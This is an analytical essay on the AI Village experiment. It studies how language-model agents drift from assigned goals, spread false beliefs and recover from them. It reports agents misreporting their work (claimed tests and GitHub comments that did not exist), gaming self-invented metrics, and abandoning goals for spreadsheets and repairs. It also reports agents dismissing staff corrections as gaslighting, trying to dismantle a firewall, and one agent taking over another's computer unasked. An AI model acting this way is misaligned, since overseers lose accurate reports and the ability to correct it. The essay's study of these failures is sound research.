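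Kozobarich may be describing the same episode when she writes that the agents hallucinated a document, searched for it for a day and took the staff's correction as gaslighting, but she does not name the document. If it was o3's spreadsheet, she repeats the staff's mistake. She also quotes the second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote in a history of the Village that the incident was "a formative moment in village history" and that the agents had chosen to trust their collective experience. An agent that reads this history has a reason to doubt the staff's next correction, even if it is right.

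### What shared beliefs mean for drift

By mid-June 2025, several agents had recorded the same false belief. There was only one original error, which the other agents copied, so the agents were not independent observations. Counting each one separately would overstate how often a belief arose from experience and outlasted a session. The same problem affects any behaviour that agents can pick up from the chat. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken software made other agents doubt their own computers.

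For days, the agents falsely believed that a contact list existed. This was not value drift, because their goal stayed the same. They were looking for people to invite, and they went back to inviting people once they gave up on the list.

We can measure the effect of such a belief by deleting it. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) did this with agents that built towers and kept notes on what they learned. One agent had noted that it must throw the blocks into place. An otherwise identical copy without that note built a taller tower. Different agents had recorded different false beliefs, and the paper suggests that sharing what they know could help correct them, but the contact list shows that sharing can also spread false beliefs.

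More capable models have the same problem. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by a viewer called floomf2653, uses the Village's replays to reconstruct a case from August 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had taken out a loan on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. On 6 August it was considering selling a bet at a loss to repay the loan. That afternoon someone broke into its account and transferred most of its money out.

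GLM-5.2, which was looking after the other agents' wellbeing, then told the chat that messages asking for repayment were part of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". About half an hour later, Claude Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory from ignoring spam to ignoring all pressure from the "loan campaign". By the next morning, payments from other users had restored its balance, but it refused to repay the loan even if someone gave it the full amount. Claude Opus 4.5 found one of its own messages passing on a request to pay. This did not fit the story of a campaign, so it suspected that someone had impersonated it, and GLM-5.2 accepted that explanation too.

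floomf2653 argues that GLM-5.2's warning led Claude Opus 4.6 to stop seeing repayment as the honest thing to do. If so, this comes much closer to value drift than the contact list does. But Claude Opus 4.6 also said that repaying would use up most of its balance and contradict its goal, which could explain the refusal without any change in its values. To separate these causes, one could rerun the afternoon with the same goal and the same break-in but without GLM-5.2's messages.

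In a few experiments, Sage gave Village goals to single agents, and Tekofsky reports that they were typically about as effective as the whole Village. She gives no scores and doesn't list the models or goals, so the result is only a rough guide. It is consistent with *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), in which copies of a model that debated without guidance did worse than models that corrected their own answers alone.

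Working in a group can also help agents. In the games contest, agents copied each other's choice of game, and Tekofsky writes that the copiers scored higher than they would have alone. When Sage reran the contest without shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it found. If a single agent still does about as well as the group on most goals, the time lost to errors and duplicated work must roughly offset what the extra agents contribute. Single-agent runs lasting months would also be useful for studying drift, because an agent working alone can't have copied a false belief from another agent in the chat.

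## Agents that left their assigned goals

Goal abandonment is working for a sustained period on something other than the assigned goal. Agents in the Village sometimes spent days or weeks on work that did little for the goal Sage had given them. This resembles value drift more closely than the false beliefs did, because these agents worked on something else even though every agent's prompt includes a reminder of the goal. The agents that spent days looking for an invented contact list were still trying to bring people to a park. The main cases of goal abandonment involve DeepSeek-V3.2 and two OpenAI agents, o3 and GPT-5, which Tekofsky calls "notorious" for neglecting goals to work on spreadsheets.

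### o3's spreadsheets

In September 2025, Tekofsky wrote that o3 had spent weeks ignoring its prompts and working on a master spreadsheet, and was 856 rows deep. She doesn't say which spreadsheet, but a screenshot in her post shows o3 formatting cells while other agents design an art exhibition, write up a game and code a communication analysis app. Those tasks look like exercises from the goal that began on 18 July, when Sage asked the agents to design a benchmark for open-ended work and test themselves on it.

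According to AI Digest, the agents wrote documentation for two weeks, until someone told them to take the tests. Claude Opus 4 then reported finishing more than 50, though Tekofsky writes that it had done only a fraction of them. o3 spent days scrolling through a spreadsheet's version history. If the 856 rows belonged to the benchmark's scoresheet, o3 was keeping scores for tests it wasn't taking, rather than pursuing a project of its own.

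o3's session notes, which AI Digest quotes, show how it got stuck. The list of old versions kept jumping back to the top, and o3 resolved to keep scrolling until it reached late July. It spent the next contest, in August, searching for the spreadsheet it had forgotten to name. When Sage later asked the agents to give each other therapy, o3 wrote that it tended to blame outside faults instead of questioning its own approach. An agent that likes spreadsheets and an agent that can't give up on a broken one would both fill a week with spreadsheets, but o3's notes point to trouble giving up.

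The other agents also abandoned an assigned goal. In the first week of September, Sage had them hold a debate tournament. They stopped debating to document supposed software bugs, although Binksmith repeatedly told them to return to the debates. They could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they reported. o3 won the debates, as judged by the agents themselves, so it could evidently do well at a goal that required only writing.

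### The leftover repository

The case that best shows how agents leave an assigned goal began in October 2025, when Sage asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Binksmith encouraged them to work only on this until the next goal began. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes the website they built, where people could check which benefits they qualified for. o3 wrote programs that turned a spreadsheet of benefits into data for the site, and kept them in a GitHub repository called poverty-etl.

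On the last day, 31 October, o3 needed to add two spaces to one line of the file GitHub used to deploy the site automatically. The file was written in YAML, a settings format in which indentation matters. GitHub's web editor failed to save the change, and the access tokens o3 generated lost characters when it copied them. Several agents worked on the problem all day without fixing it. By then they had emailed more than 50 organisations, the only substantive reply had been a polite refusal, and nobody outside the Village had used the site.

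The agents spent the next two weeks making a daily puzzle game. On 17 November, Binksmith gave them the new goal "Start a Substack and join the blogosphere". In his kickoff message, printed in AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025), he told each agent to create its own blog, respond to other bloggers and build an audience.

Seven agents had published a blog post within about 40 minutes. Finding readers was harder. On 19 November Claude Haiku 4.5 led a campaign to comment on other people's blogs, but many sites required a login, charged for access or had comments turned off.

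In the second week, o3 was working on the poverty repository again, trying to fix a broken YAML file, and several agents stopped working on their blogs to help. At least 17 automated runs failed in a row, partly because o3 had been editing a copy of the file in a duplicate folder, so its changes never reached the repository. AI Digest says the episode lasted nine days but dates the crisis to 24–26 November. The goal ended on 28 November, so the episode could have lasted nine days only if the debugging had begun in the first week.

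The agents left the goal to different extents. By 27 November, the OpenAI agents had stopped blogging, while most of the others were blogging alongside their other work. GPT-5 and o3 had published nothing since the first day, and GPT-5.1 had published nothing since 19 November. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude Opus and Sonnet agents all published on 27 November. Claude Opus 4.5, which had joined on 25 November, kept answering its readers, and its blog gained 98 subscribers in a week.

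The agents also noticed that they were seeing different versions of the repository. Gemini 3 Pro counted eight versions across 11 agents, and several agents wrote blog posts about living in divergent realities. The likely explanation is that each agent had its own copy on its own computer, and such copies differ until someone synchronises them. The agents had discovered during the poverty goal that their computers did not share files, which would have explained much of the confusion. They apparently did not retain this lesson from October to November, though they did carry over the unfinished repair.

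### What o3 was pursuing

A new aim is the least likely explanation for o3's return to the repository, because o3 had already been trying to fix the same kind of fault in October. Its last memory, from 28 November, gives its role as custodian of poverty-etl. That role is unrelated to building a readership, and so are the tasks listed in the mission summary, which are preserving proof of the divergent copies, handing over a final archive and publishing farewell documents.

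But o3 had kept only one unfinished job from the October goal, without the purpose that had once justified it. AI Digest doesn't describe o3 contacting charities in November or looking for people who needed benefits. A successful repair would have automated the deployment of a site that had no users. Gemini 3.1 Pro's list of forbidden threads lost its original reason in a similar way.

o3 had already published its first post, the easy part of the new goal, and this may also have mattered. After that, an agent has to decide for itself how to find readers, and it may wait days to learn whether the attempt worked. A failed run produces an error message within minutes, so the next step in the repair was easier to see, although the failed runs show that the repair was no easier to finish.

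o3 therefore most likely returned to an unfinished repair recorded in its memory, partly because blogging offered no obvious next step. That can't explain the behaviour of agents with no memory of October, such as GPT-5.1, which joined on 14 November, and Claude Opus 4.5, which joined on 25 November. AI Digest attributes the helpers' detour to a bias towards following instructions, since o3 had asked for help and helping seemed urgent.

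Claude Opus 4.5 later described this as "gullibility". The diagnosis may be correct, but it isn't independent evidence, because a reader had suggested it. On 26 November, the reader asked in a comment on Claude Opus 4.5's blog whether its training made it too "gullible" for long tasks, and gave the YAML episode as an example. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote a post on the subject.

o3's last working day was 28 November. Tekofsky writes that Sage removed it after months of spreading hallucinated information, so its neglect of goals was not the stated reason. Retired agents can return with their memory intact, so Sage could still bring o3 back and see whether it lets go of the repository under a later goal.

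### GPT-5 and the January election

GPT-5 joined in August 2025 and opened its first goal, the games contest, by creating a spreadsheet. In September, Tekofsky thought it seemed free of its predecessors' problems but that it was too soon to tell. By early 2026, she listed it with o3 as an agent that neglected goals for weeks. The model had not changed, so this could be drift. However, AI Digest's *GPT-5*, a summary by Claude Sonnet 5.5, describes how GPT-5 played Minesweeper unsuccessfully for two weeks at the start and has since applied enormous rigour to tasks it couldn't quite finish. Tekofsky may have had more time to notice a tendency that was there from the beginning.

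On 5 January 2026, Sage asked the agents to elect a leader to choose the week's goal. The OpenAI agents went off to run an infrastructure team for the election. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* records that GPT-5 drew up an elaborate timeline and an online ballot, which it never published. The agents waited past the 10:35 deadline and began voting in the chat at 11:25. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with nine approvals each, and DeepSeek-V3.2 won the runoff seven votes to one.

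This is weak evidence that GPT-5 abandoned its goal. It was still preparing an election, which needs a way to vote, although it had made the election more complicated than necessary. The missing ballot delayed the group by less than an hour.

A week later, GPT-5 did well at a different kind of task. AI Digest's *Hack the OWASP Juice Shop hacking playground* (2026) covers a contest, starting on 12 January, to break into a deliberately insecure practice website with 110 challenges. AI Digest's profile describes GPT-5 as excellent when technical obstacles cleared, and cites its progress in this contest. This counts against the idea that GPT-5 had stopped pursuing assigned goals in general.

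The best candidate for drift in GPT-5 came later. From July 2026, its individual goal was to be the village prankster without destroying anything of value. It designed small decorations for web pages, but the pages for its big surprises stayed offline for weeks, and it posted hundreds of checks confirming that they were offline. After Binksmith nudged it, it conceded that silent checking "may undershoot actual surprise". In late August, it switched to confirming that each new chapter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's serial novels had loaded correctly.

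The prankster goal ended on 9 November, but GPT-5 kept issuing certificates. On 20 November, when the village goal was a census of the world's AI agents, its memory still identified it as "Prank Owl", and its last five sessions had the same title, about getting through a login procedure and publishing a confirmation. One would expect this if memory were maintaining the habit. But GPT-5 had collected screenshots and file fingerprints as proof of its work long before the prankster goal, and checking was part of its new job as a reviewer on the census. A fresh copy of GPT-5 given the same role might have behaved similarly.

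### Why GPT-5.2 was not an improved o3

In her review of 2025, Tekofsky reports that o3 regularly invented resources and abandoned goals for spreadsheets, and that GPT-5.2 had not shown either failure. These are two models with different weights. GPT-5.2 joined on 12 December 2025, two weeks after o3's last day, with no memory of o3's projects, and worked on different goals with a different group of agents. To show that one agent had improved, Sage would have needed to keep o3 running, or bring it back, and find that it had begun to stay on task.

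Tekofsky was also judging GPT-5.2 on its first weeks, and its later work was less reassuring. On 6 July 2026, Sage gave it the goal of maximising YouTube views. AI Digest's *GPT-5.2* reports that the model posted a few short videos, after which people who weren't logged in began to see an error message. GPT-5.2 stopped uploading and spent months collecting screenshots and file fingerprints to document the fault. It later made videos about this evidence and traded links with other agents. Its traffic reports showed about 188 views and one visit from outside.

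AI Digest concludes that GPT-5.2 put more effort into proving what people could watch than into winning viewers, but it faced a real obstacle, so this isn't a simple case of an agent leaving its goal. The contrast with its first weeks doesn't show that GPT-5.2 had drifted either, because the task had changed. Its first act in the Village was already to offer another agent a file along with its exact size and fingerprint.

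### DeepSeek-V3.2's own metrics

DeepSeek-V3.2 more often kept the assigned subject but produced its own procedures and scores instead of doing the work. For four days in June 2026, Sage asked the agents to beat the hardest games they could without code or solvers. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V3.2 writing procedures with names such as KCDW and SPATTERN for every game in the room. At least one was useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited it with making it check its inventory before a puzzle. But the software sent DeepSeek-V3.2 six messages saying that it seemed to be idling and should work on its goal.

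These nudges are the closest thing to a 2026 measurement of time off task, but they measure it poorly. The software reacts to chat messages that suggest idling, so an agent working on the wrong project may never trigger it. A better measure would classify every computer session by whether it served the current goal. Researchers could try this with Sage's dataset, but they would need to check the screenshots, because AI Village warns that an agent's description of its own work is only a claim.

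From July to November 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2's goal was to maximise the quality and quantity of its relationships with agents outside the Village. According to AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, it awarded itself points and once reported its relationship quality as "210.625% enhanced". GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2 were among the agents that warned it against scoring relationships. It apologised but continued scoring them. It also reported posting seven technical comments on GitHub, but Claude Opus 4.8 checked and found that none had appeared, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score for itself fell from 98 to about 30.

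For about a week, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose to congratulate almost no one, to protect a percentage it had labelled "Category A". It counted more than 200 of these "strategic skips" as successes. Ignoring other agents is a poor way to build relationships, so the metric it had invented was now working against its goal. This is closer to value drift than o3's repair job, since DeepSeek-V3.2 was treating the number as worth pursuing for its own sake. It later called the framework misaligned with the goal and dropped it, which suggests that the change did not last. The metric was also not its first, since it had invented a scoring system for chess in its early months.

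These schemes also affected other agents. By AI Digest's count, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave other agents about one more task per hour than it received, the highest rate of the 16 agents compared. It also tried to apply one of its made-up metrics to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along. AI Digest subtitled its post on persuasion by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro "Numbermaxxing, patternmaxxing and evangelizing", and "numbermaxxing" fairly describes the relationship scores.

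### Four explanations for goal abandonment

If leaving goals is a habit of the model, a fresh copy with an empty memory should also leave them, and for the same kind of work. GPT-5's first-day spreadsheet and GPT-5.2's first file fit this prediction. So does the weeks-long campaign GPT-5.1 began soon after joining. AI Digest's *GPT-5.1* describes the agent defending the only version of a telemetry dataset it would accept as official, although the data never arrived. But such a habit can't by itself explain why o3 chose that particular repository.

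Memory of an earlier task can explain that choice. If it does, an agent should return to specific old work, and deleting the relevant lines from its memory should stop it. Tekofsky describes how hard such notes are to outweigh. If an agent has recorded 37 interface errors, a correction from staff adds only one line against them. An unfinished project could crowd out a new goal in the same way, even with a reminder in the prompt. In November, o3 returned to an earlier unfinished job instead of the more recent puzzle game, so recency does not explain its choice.

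Repeatedly compressing an agent's context is probably not enough to make it lose a goal. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) followed coding agents through builds that took hours and about a thousand model calls, and the software compressed their context several times along the way. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its first plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but its work served the goal throughout. Most of the unplanned work came from changes approved during the build. These agents are newer than o3, and each had a single game to build and no abandoned project in its notes, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from a leftover task.

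Poor prioritising would mean that the agent still pursues the goal but misjudges what would help. Such an agent should do well when the next step is obvious and return to useful work when someone points out the mistake. GPT-5's success in the hacking contest and o3's in the debates fit this explanation. The agents' responses to reminders fit it less well. Binksmith's messages failed to bring the agents back to the debates in September, and GPT-5 agreed that its "evidence discipline" had become overbearing but continued to issue certificates. At best, these agents could recognise a bad priority but did not act on it for long.

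If agents leave their goals by imitation, one should leave first and others should follow after reading its messages. The agents that helped o3 in November fit this pattern, but they may have been obeying its requests rather than copying its behaviour. Sage could test this by replaying the second week of blogging in two versions, one that hides only o3's requests for help from the other agents and one that also hides its progress reports. If the other agents stayed with their blogs only in the second version, that would favour imitation.

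An agent can also imitate its own earlier actions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) cites 2025 work by Arike and colleagues, who found that several agents drifted from their goals in a simulated stock-trading task, mainly because of pattern-matching. This may also be why GPT-4o's pauses grew longer during the first fundraiser. Similarly, ten attempts at a repair could make an eleventh more likely, whatever the agent's goal. Clearing o3's recent actions from its prompt while leaving its memory intact would test this. If o3 then went back to blogging, repetition had kept it at the repository. If it reopened the YAML file instead, the cause was more likely its memory or the model itself.

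## Gemini 2.5 Pro's despair, its belief in a hostile computer and its recovery

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best single agent to study for drift. It joined the Village on 24 April 2025 and was still working in late November 2026. By then it had taken 358,414 computer actions in 10,281 sessions, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. In the summer of 2025 it blamed its browser when clicks failed. A year later it was writing about an intelligent adversary inside its computer, until the other agents talked it out of this belief.

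The model behind the agent may have changed early on. In May 2025, about two weeks after the agent joined, *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* (Baddepudi, Yang and Lučić, 2025) announced a new preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A complaint on Google's developer forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, accuses Google of silently redirecting requests for the March version to a newer one. If Sage was using the March version, the agent may have received new weights in its first weeks without Sage changing anything. The main episodes came later, so the possible change mostly affects comparisons with the agent's first month.

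### The merchandise contest

On 26 June 2025, Sage asked each of four agents to open an online shop and said the agent with the most profit would win. The agents designed T-shirts and stickers for services such as Printful, which print an item only when someone orders it. At the end, Binksmith checked the agents' Printful accounts and announced the results, which AI Digest reproduces.

| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Orders | Orders the agent thought it had |
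|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 | 0 |

The three losing agents averaged $43, and Gemini made about half that. In AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, Gemini recounts the contest and Sage's staff correct it in notes. Viewers in the chat had invented a boom in bear-themed goods, and Gemini dropped its planned design, a neural network opening like a flower, for a Japanese bear. Gemini was gullible, but it was trying to win by following what it took to be market demand.

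Gemini's trouble began on the first day, when it couldn't get through a sign-up form and blamed Firefox's password manager. Over the next two weeks it reported that Printful's "Publish" button did not respond, that a drawing program opened whenever it tried to continue, and that it could no longer reach the folder with its designs. According to the staff's notes, the password manager was not at fault, and most of the other bugs were Gemini's own mistakes. It tended to click in the wrong place or fill in a field incorrectly, then blame the system. However, the software behind its terminal, where it types commands, did have a fault at one point.

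On 9 July, Gemini published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" on Telegraph, a site where anyone can post an article instantly. Carrigan reproduces part of the text in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*. Gemini wrote that it was "trapped by a series of catastrophic system failures" and blamed "a fundamentally broken environment", not a lack of strategy or effort. It hoped someone from Sage's team or the Village's community would see the message. The staff point out that it had already emailed their help desk and ignored the reply.

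Carrigan, in *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*, wonders whether Gemini's plea was the first well-documented case of a language model posting a public message without a direct instruction. Nobody had asked Gemini to write it, but Telegraph was an ordinary tool in this contest. Claude Opus 4 published more than 25 articles there to advertise its shop. The plea was also relevant to the contest's goal, since Gemini complained that it could not compete.

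Zak and Larissa, whom Gemini calls the Village's administrators, stepped in the next day. Zak found that Gemini was clicking on the wrong things because it was misusing the function that returns a button's coordinates. Google's Gemini Team wrote in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that the model excels at multimodal understanding, which includes images and video, but this evidently did not ensure that it could click accurately. After a full restart and what Tekofsky calls a pep talk, Gemini went back to work and uploaded its T-shirt with five days to spare.

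Gemini's position had never been as bad as it claimed. Its first shop had opened 13 days before the end, several days before the plea, but by Gemini's own account it had only a day left to list the T-shirt. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, goes further, stating that Gemini never listed a product, although it sold four. The summary probably relied on Gemini's own messages, so anyone who judged the agent's performance from summaries like this one would repeat the agent's mistake.

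Sage may have made things worse by closing the chat to human visitors partway through the contest. Tekofsky writes that Gemini began to break down after this. Visitors had been correcting the agents' misunderstandings. After Claude Opus 4 had spent more than 75 minutes trying to create its store, a visitor called paleink told it that the "Create store" button worked and that the shop's name was too long. With the visitors gone, Gemini had fewer chances to learn that it was misclicking. But the closure can't explain why Gemini began blaming the computer, because it had already blamed Firefox while visitors could still write in the chat.

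The plea doesn't show whether Gemini felt anything, because a model trained on human writing could produce a cry for help either way. Sage set the question aside when it introduced the LessWrong copy of *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts*. "Despair" here refers only to what Gemini wrote and how it acted.

### How memory sustained the belief

In September 2025, Tekofsky described a feedback loop in the agents' memory, which she called "a sort of continuous drift". Suppose Gemini clicks beside a button and nothing happens. It concludes that the interface is broken and records an error in its memory, which it reads before its next click. If that click also misses, a broken interface seems the obvious cause, and Gemini records another error.

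In Tekofsky's example of 37 recorded errors, the next misclick becomes the 38th, while the staff's correction is still only one line. Those 38 errors are weak evidence of broken software. For an agent that often misclicks, a button is about as likely to be unresponsive when the software works as when it is broken. By Bayes' rule, each failed click multiplies the odds of a fault by the ratio of those two likelihoods. If the ratio is close enough to 1, even 38 failed clicks should barely change the odds. But Gemini recorded each failed click as a fault, rather than as a failure of unknown cause, and used the earlier faults to diagnose the later ones.

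The correction should also count for more than a single entry, because it offers a different explanation for every earlier error. But it would have its full effect only if Gemini went back and relabeled the old entries. This was harder because the terminal fault was real, so at least one of Gemini's complaints had been correct.

The pep talk seems to have changed how Gemini responded to the supposed bugs more than whether it believed in them. Tekofsky contrasts a discouraged Gemini that would give up on reading its email with a later one that saw itself as a plucky hero fighting bugs that would eventually give way. It still believed in them on 17 July, a week after the repair, when it emailed the help desk about "critical" issues with Printful. paleink, who was back in the reopened chat, worked out that Gemini was trying to sell shirts for less than Printful charged to make them, so the site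 would not let it continue.

Gemini later added notes to its memory not to get discouraged and not to blame technical problems on outside causes. The second note directly addressed its belief in a hostile computer, but an agent can have a rule in memory and still not follow it, as Claude Opus 4.7 found with its duplicate messages.

### A catalogue of bugs, and how it spread

By the end of 2025, Gemini was giving its problems names. Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, list "The Schrodinger's Repository", "The Seven Layers of Validation Hell" and "the Paperclip-Labyrinth". Both watch the Village but are not affiliated with Sage, and they present their article as extended observation, not as science.

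They describe how one of these bugs, the "chat-to-calculator bug", came about. Gemini believed that its toolbar had a chat icon, although there was none. When it clicked where it thought the icon was, the calculator opened. Gemini then reported receiving messages through the imaginary icon while using the real chat to tell the other agents that it couldn't reach them. So some of the supposed bugs began with a false belief about what was on the screen, rather than a simple misclick.

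Gemini still pursued some goals despite the catalogue. During the blogging goal of November 2025 it posted 17 times, using its complaints as material, and titled two of the posts "Anatomy of a Cascading Failure". *The best lack all conviction* (2025) lists it among the agents still publishing on 27 November.

Tekofsky writes that Gemini convinced the entire Village that its interface and computer were broken. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that Gemini once led the other agents in a week-long debugging session in which they documented 26 bugs. They also watched the Claude agents gradually stop trusting what they saw on their own screens and stop attempting tasks they could have done. A written bug report can make this worse because other agents may record an invented detail and base decisions on it, as Kozobarich explains elsewhere.

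By AI Digest's count, the other agents agreed to 97% of the 155 requests Gemini made of them. But they also made this kind of mistake without Gemini's influence. Claude Opus 4 had blamed a working button during the merchandise contest, and o3 spent hours failing to find an export button that was apparently there all along. So some of what looks like a belief spreading may be several agents making the same error separately. Vocabulary could help distinguish the two, because an agent that reports a "Phantom Edit Desynchronization" almost certainly got the term from the Geminis, while one that complains about a dead button may have reached that conclusion alone.

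A shared belief also made the staff's corrections less effective. At various times, the agents decided that the staff were gaslighting them or committing the "industry standard 'blame the user' fallacy". They once convinced themselves that the staff had not spoken to them for two months.

On day 252, 9 December 2025, Binksmith told the agents that most of their problems were user error. Gemini recorded this as "The Day 252 Operational Reset: The Great Misinterpretation". According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, it wrote that its whole list of named failures consisted of "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". Gemini had reinterpreted the old entries, which went much further than adding a line of correction. If those entries alone had sustained the belief, the reset should have ended it.

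But the belief came back during a chess tournament that month. On the last day, Gemini asked the help desk to fix "game-breaking bugs", and the staff told it to do its best with workarounds. Gemini called the staff's behaviour "deeply disappointing", quit the tournament and appointed itself the tournament's historian. It clearly dropped its goal because it thought its tools were broken. The staff may have contributed by not disputing that the bugs existed. Gemini had just learned to blame itself, but it could have taken "workarounds" as confirmation that the software was broken.

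### The Hostile Environment Manifesto

In June 2026, the village goal was for the agents to beat the hardest games they could. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote AI Digest's account of the next goal, *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026). According to that account, in the week before 22 June Gemini never officially played its game, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and documented "systemic hostile attacks" 58 times. Gemini also tried to install Hyphanet, a peer-to-peer network designed to resist censorship, so that it could publish a manifesto.

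In its "Hostile Environment Manifesto", Gemini claimed to have "irrefutable proof" of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system", according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*. Gemini also kept repeating the phrase "The watch is unbroken" and built a simulation that let other people experience its situation.

The belief had changed since the plea for help. In July 2025, Gemini thought that its environment was broken. By the time Kozobarich and Horwitz published their article in February 2026, it was writing about "systemic hostility" and "adaptive security barriers". In June 2026, it thought that someone intelligent was working against it. An intelligent adversary can explain any result, so Gemini could fit both failures and successes to this belief. On 22 June, it searched the web for a graphical program to control iptables, the Linux firewall, and got ordinary results.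 It announced that its refined search had "successfully bypassed the network blockade" and that the adversary must be filtering by keyword.

That day Tekofsky gave all the agents a new goal, to help Gemini 2.5 Pro. She told them they could operate its computer through a web browser on request, and asked them to support only actions they truly believed would improve its situation. This instruction mattered because the agents had often agreed with each other's mistakes. Fifteen agents turned up, although GPT-5.1 was reluctant to lose its progress in a game.

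Gemini 2.5 Pro welcomed the help but wanted to use it to dismantle the firewall. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that 2.5 Pro might be wrong, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 urged it to leave the firewall alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried therapeutic language, and Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested playing a game. Gemini 3.1 Pro took over 2.5 Pro's computer without asking. Claude Opus 4.8 then noticed that the agents were ganging up on 2.5 Pro and proposed that they wait for it to answer.

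Gemini replied that it would prove its case with Firestarter, an old firewall program. After GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 objected, it accepted that this would be "unscientific". The agents wanted it to try two simple commands first: curl, which fetches a web page, and one that simulates installing a program without changing anything. Both worked. Gemini concluded that the results disproved its blockade hypothesis and formally retracted the "hostile adversary" framework.

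AI Village says all this took nine minutes. AI Digest's timestamps suggest the formal retraction came about an hour after Tekofsky's message, so the nine minutes may cover only the first exchange. Either way, the recovery was fast. The successful commands probably mattered more than the conversation, because their results were hard to reconcile with Gemini's story.

After retracting, Gemini installed Hyphanet with the other agents' help. Several of them typed into its terminal at the same time and garbled the commands, so for a while others really were interfering with its computer, but Hyphanet was running by 17:36. Gemini used it to publish a page about its retraction, titled "A New Doctrine", and to start a blog.

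Gemini may also have been partly giving in. It agreed to 96% of the 450 requests that other agents made of it during its stay, so agreeing with fifteen agents was normal behaviour for it and doesn't prove that its beliefs had changed. Its memory is better evidence of a change, since AI Village reports that the memory contained the full correction at the end of the day and still did a week later.

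### What lasted after the recovery

After the intervention, Gemini accepted village goals again and tried to achieve them, but it was no more successful than before. It no longer believed in an adversary but still blamed its tools. AI Village writes that for Gemini, "everything is now a bug". It mostly misclicked and had strange ideas about how to solve technical problems, as it had a year earlier.

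In a November 2026 profile for AI Digest, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that the retraction "didn't hold for long", but didn't say when it failed or whether Gemini came to believe in the adversary again. AI Village checked the memory after only a week, so both accounts could be right. The profile could also be referring to Gemini's continued bug reports, in which case Gemini's retraction of its belief in the adversary may have lasted.

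On 6 July, Sage gave Gemini the individual goal of writing a web serial. Its command line wasn't working, so it pasted the chapters into the chat, and Claude Opus 4.8 edited and published them. By mid-October the serial had passed 3,000 chapters. Gemini then wrote more novels, and a collection that had passed 4,400 poems by 6 November. Claude often had to correct numbering and duplicate titles, but Gemini was clearly working on the goal. It could do this kind of work well enough to keep going, and another agent handled the websites it had failed to use before.

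The old problems returned in November. During a period set aside for reflection, Gemini twice panicked that all of its code repositories had vanished, when it had only misread the list. On 11 November it moved to a more technical role in the census of AI agents, where it reported that the site's search and filters were "completely broken". It later conceded that its testing method was flawed. AI Digest acknowledges that some of Gemini's difficulties with text input and the browser were real, but finds that it blamed the tool before checking.

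Gemini also repeatedly broke its promises. GPT-6 Astra ordered it several times to stop handling work nobody had assigned it. Each time it promised "disciplined, silent inaction" and then acted on a command meant for another agent. A retraction from Gemini may need the same caution, because it can be clear and apparently complete but still have little effect on what the agent does next.

### Value drift, a false belief, a trait or a style

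The case for value drift is strongest in June 2026, when Gemini was supposed to play a game but spent its time on a manifesto. But if an adversary really had taken over its computer, dealing with the adversary first would have made sense for almost any goal. Correcting the belief is therefore a useful way to test whether Gemini's values had changed, and Sage came close to running that test on 22 June. Gemini dropped its belief in the adversary and went back to its assigned goals, which suggests that its values had not changed. However, the agents corrected the belief, put social pressure on Gemini and helped with its computer all at once, so the effect of the correction can't be separated from the others.

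A false belief sustained by memory explains this recovery better. It also explains why one line from the staff was not enough in 2025. It doesn't explain why the belief returned so soon after day 252. Gemini had rewritten its memory to blame itself by then, so something other than that memory must have produced the first new bug report.

A trait of the model could do that. Gemini blamed Firefox on the first day of the merchandise contest, before it had logged two weeks of shop errors, and it was still blaming its tools in November 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model from the same company, behaved similarly in some ways. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that it described the Village as an adversary that "evolves specific resistances", and that it asked for a human volunteer to reproduce its bugs when Binksmith said they were mistakes. But Tekofsky found that it persisted through setbacks without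 expressing distress. If Google's training produces a tendency to blame the environment, it may not always produce despair as well.

The tendency also doesn't cover all of Gemini's claims about the world. When AI Village reviewed the agents' outreach emails in 2025, it found that Gemini's seven were truthful and that Gemini was unreliable mainly about what counted as a bug. By November 2026 its errors were broader, and other agents had to correct quotations it had invented or misattributed. Gemini might have changed over time, but it was also summarizing other agents' views by then, which gave it far more opportunities to misquote than sending seven emails did.

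Some of the apparent drift is probably just Gemini's style. It described its corrections as dramatically as its complaints. In November 2026, it wrote in its memory that a series of failed code submissions had been a "crucible of public failure" that began its engineering career. When it thought Google might be about to retire its model, it wrote that it had "made peace with my own erasure". An agent that writes like this about everything will sound extreme even when its beliefs aren't. That limits what word-based sentiment scores can show, and the summaries of its reasoning are no more reliable, because their voice changed too. But a dramatic style can't explain why Gemini quit the chess tournament or tried to dismantle its firewall.

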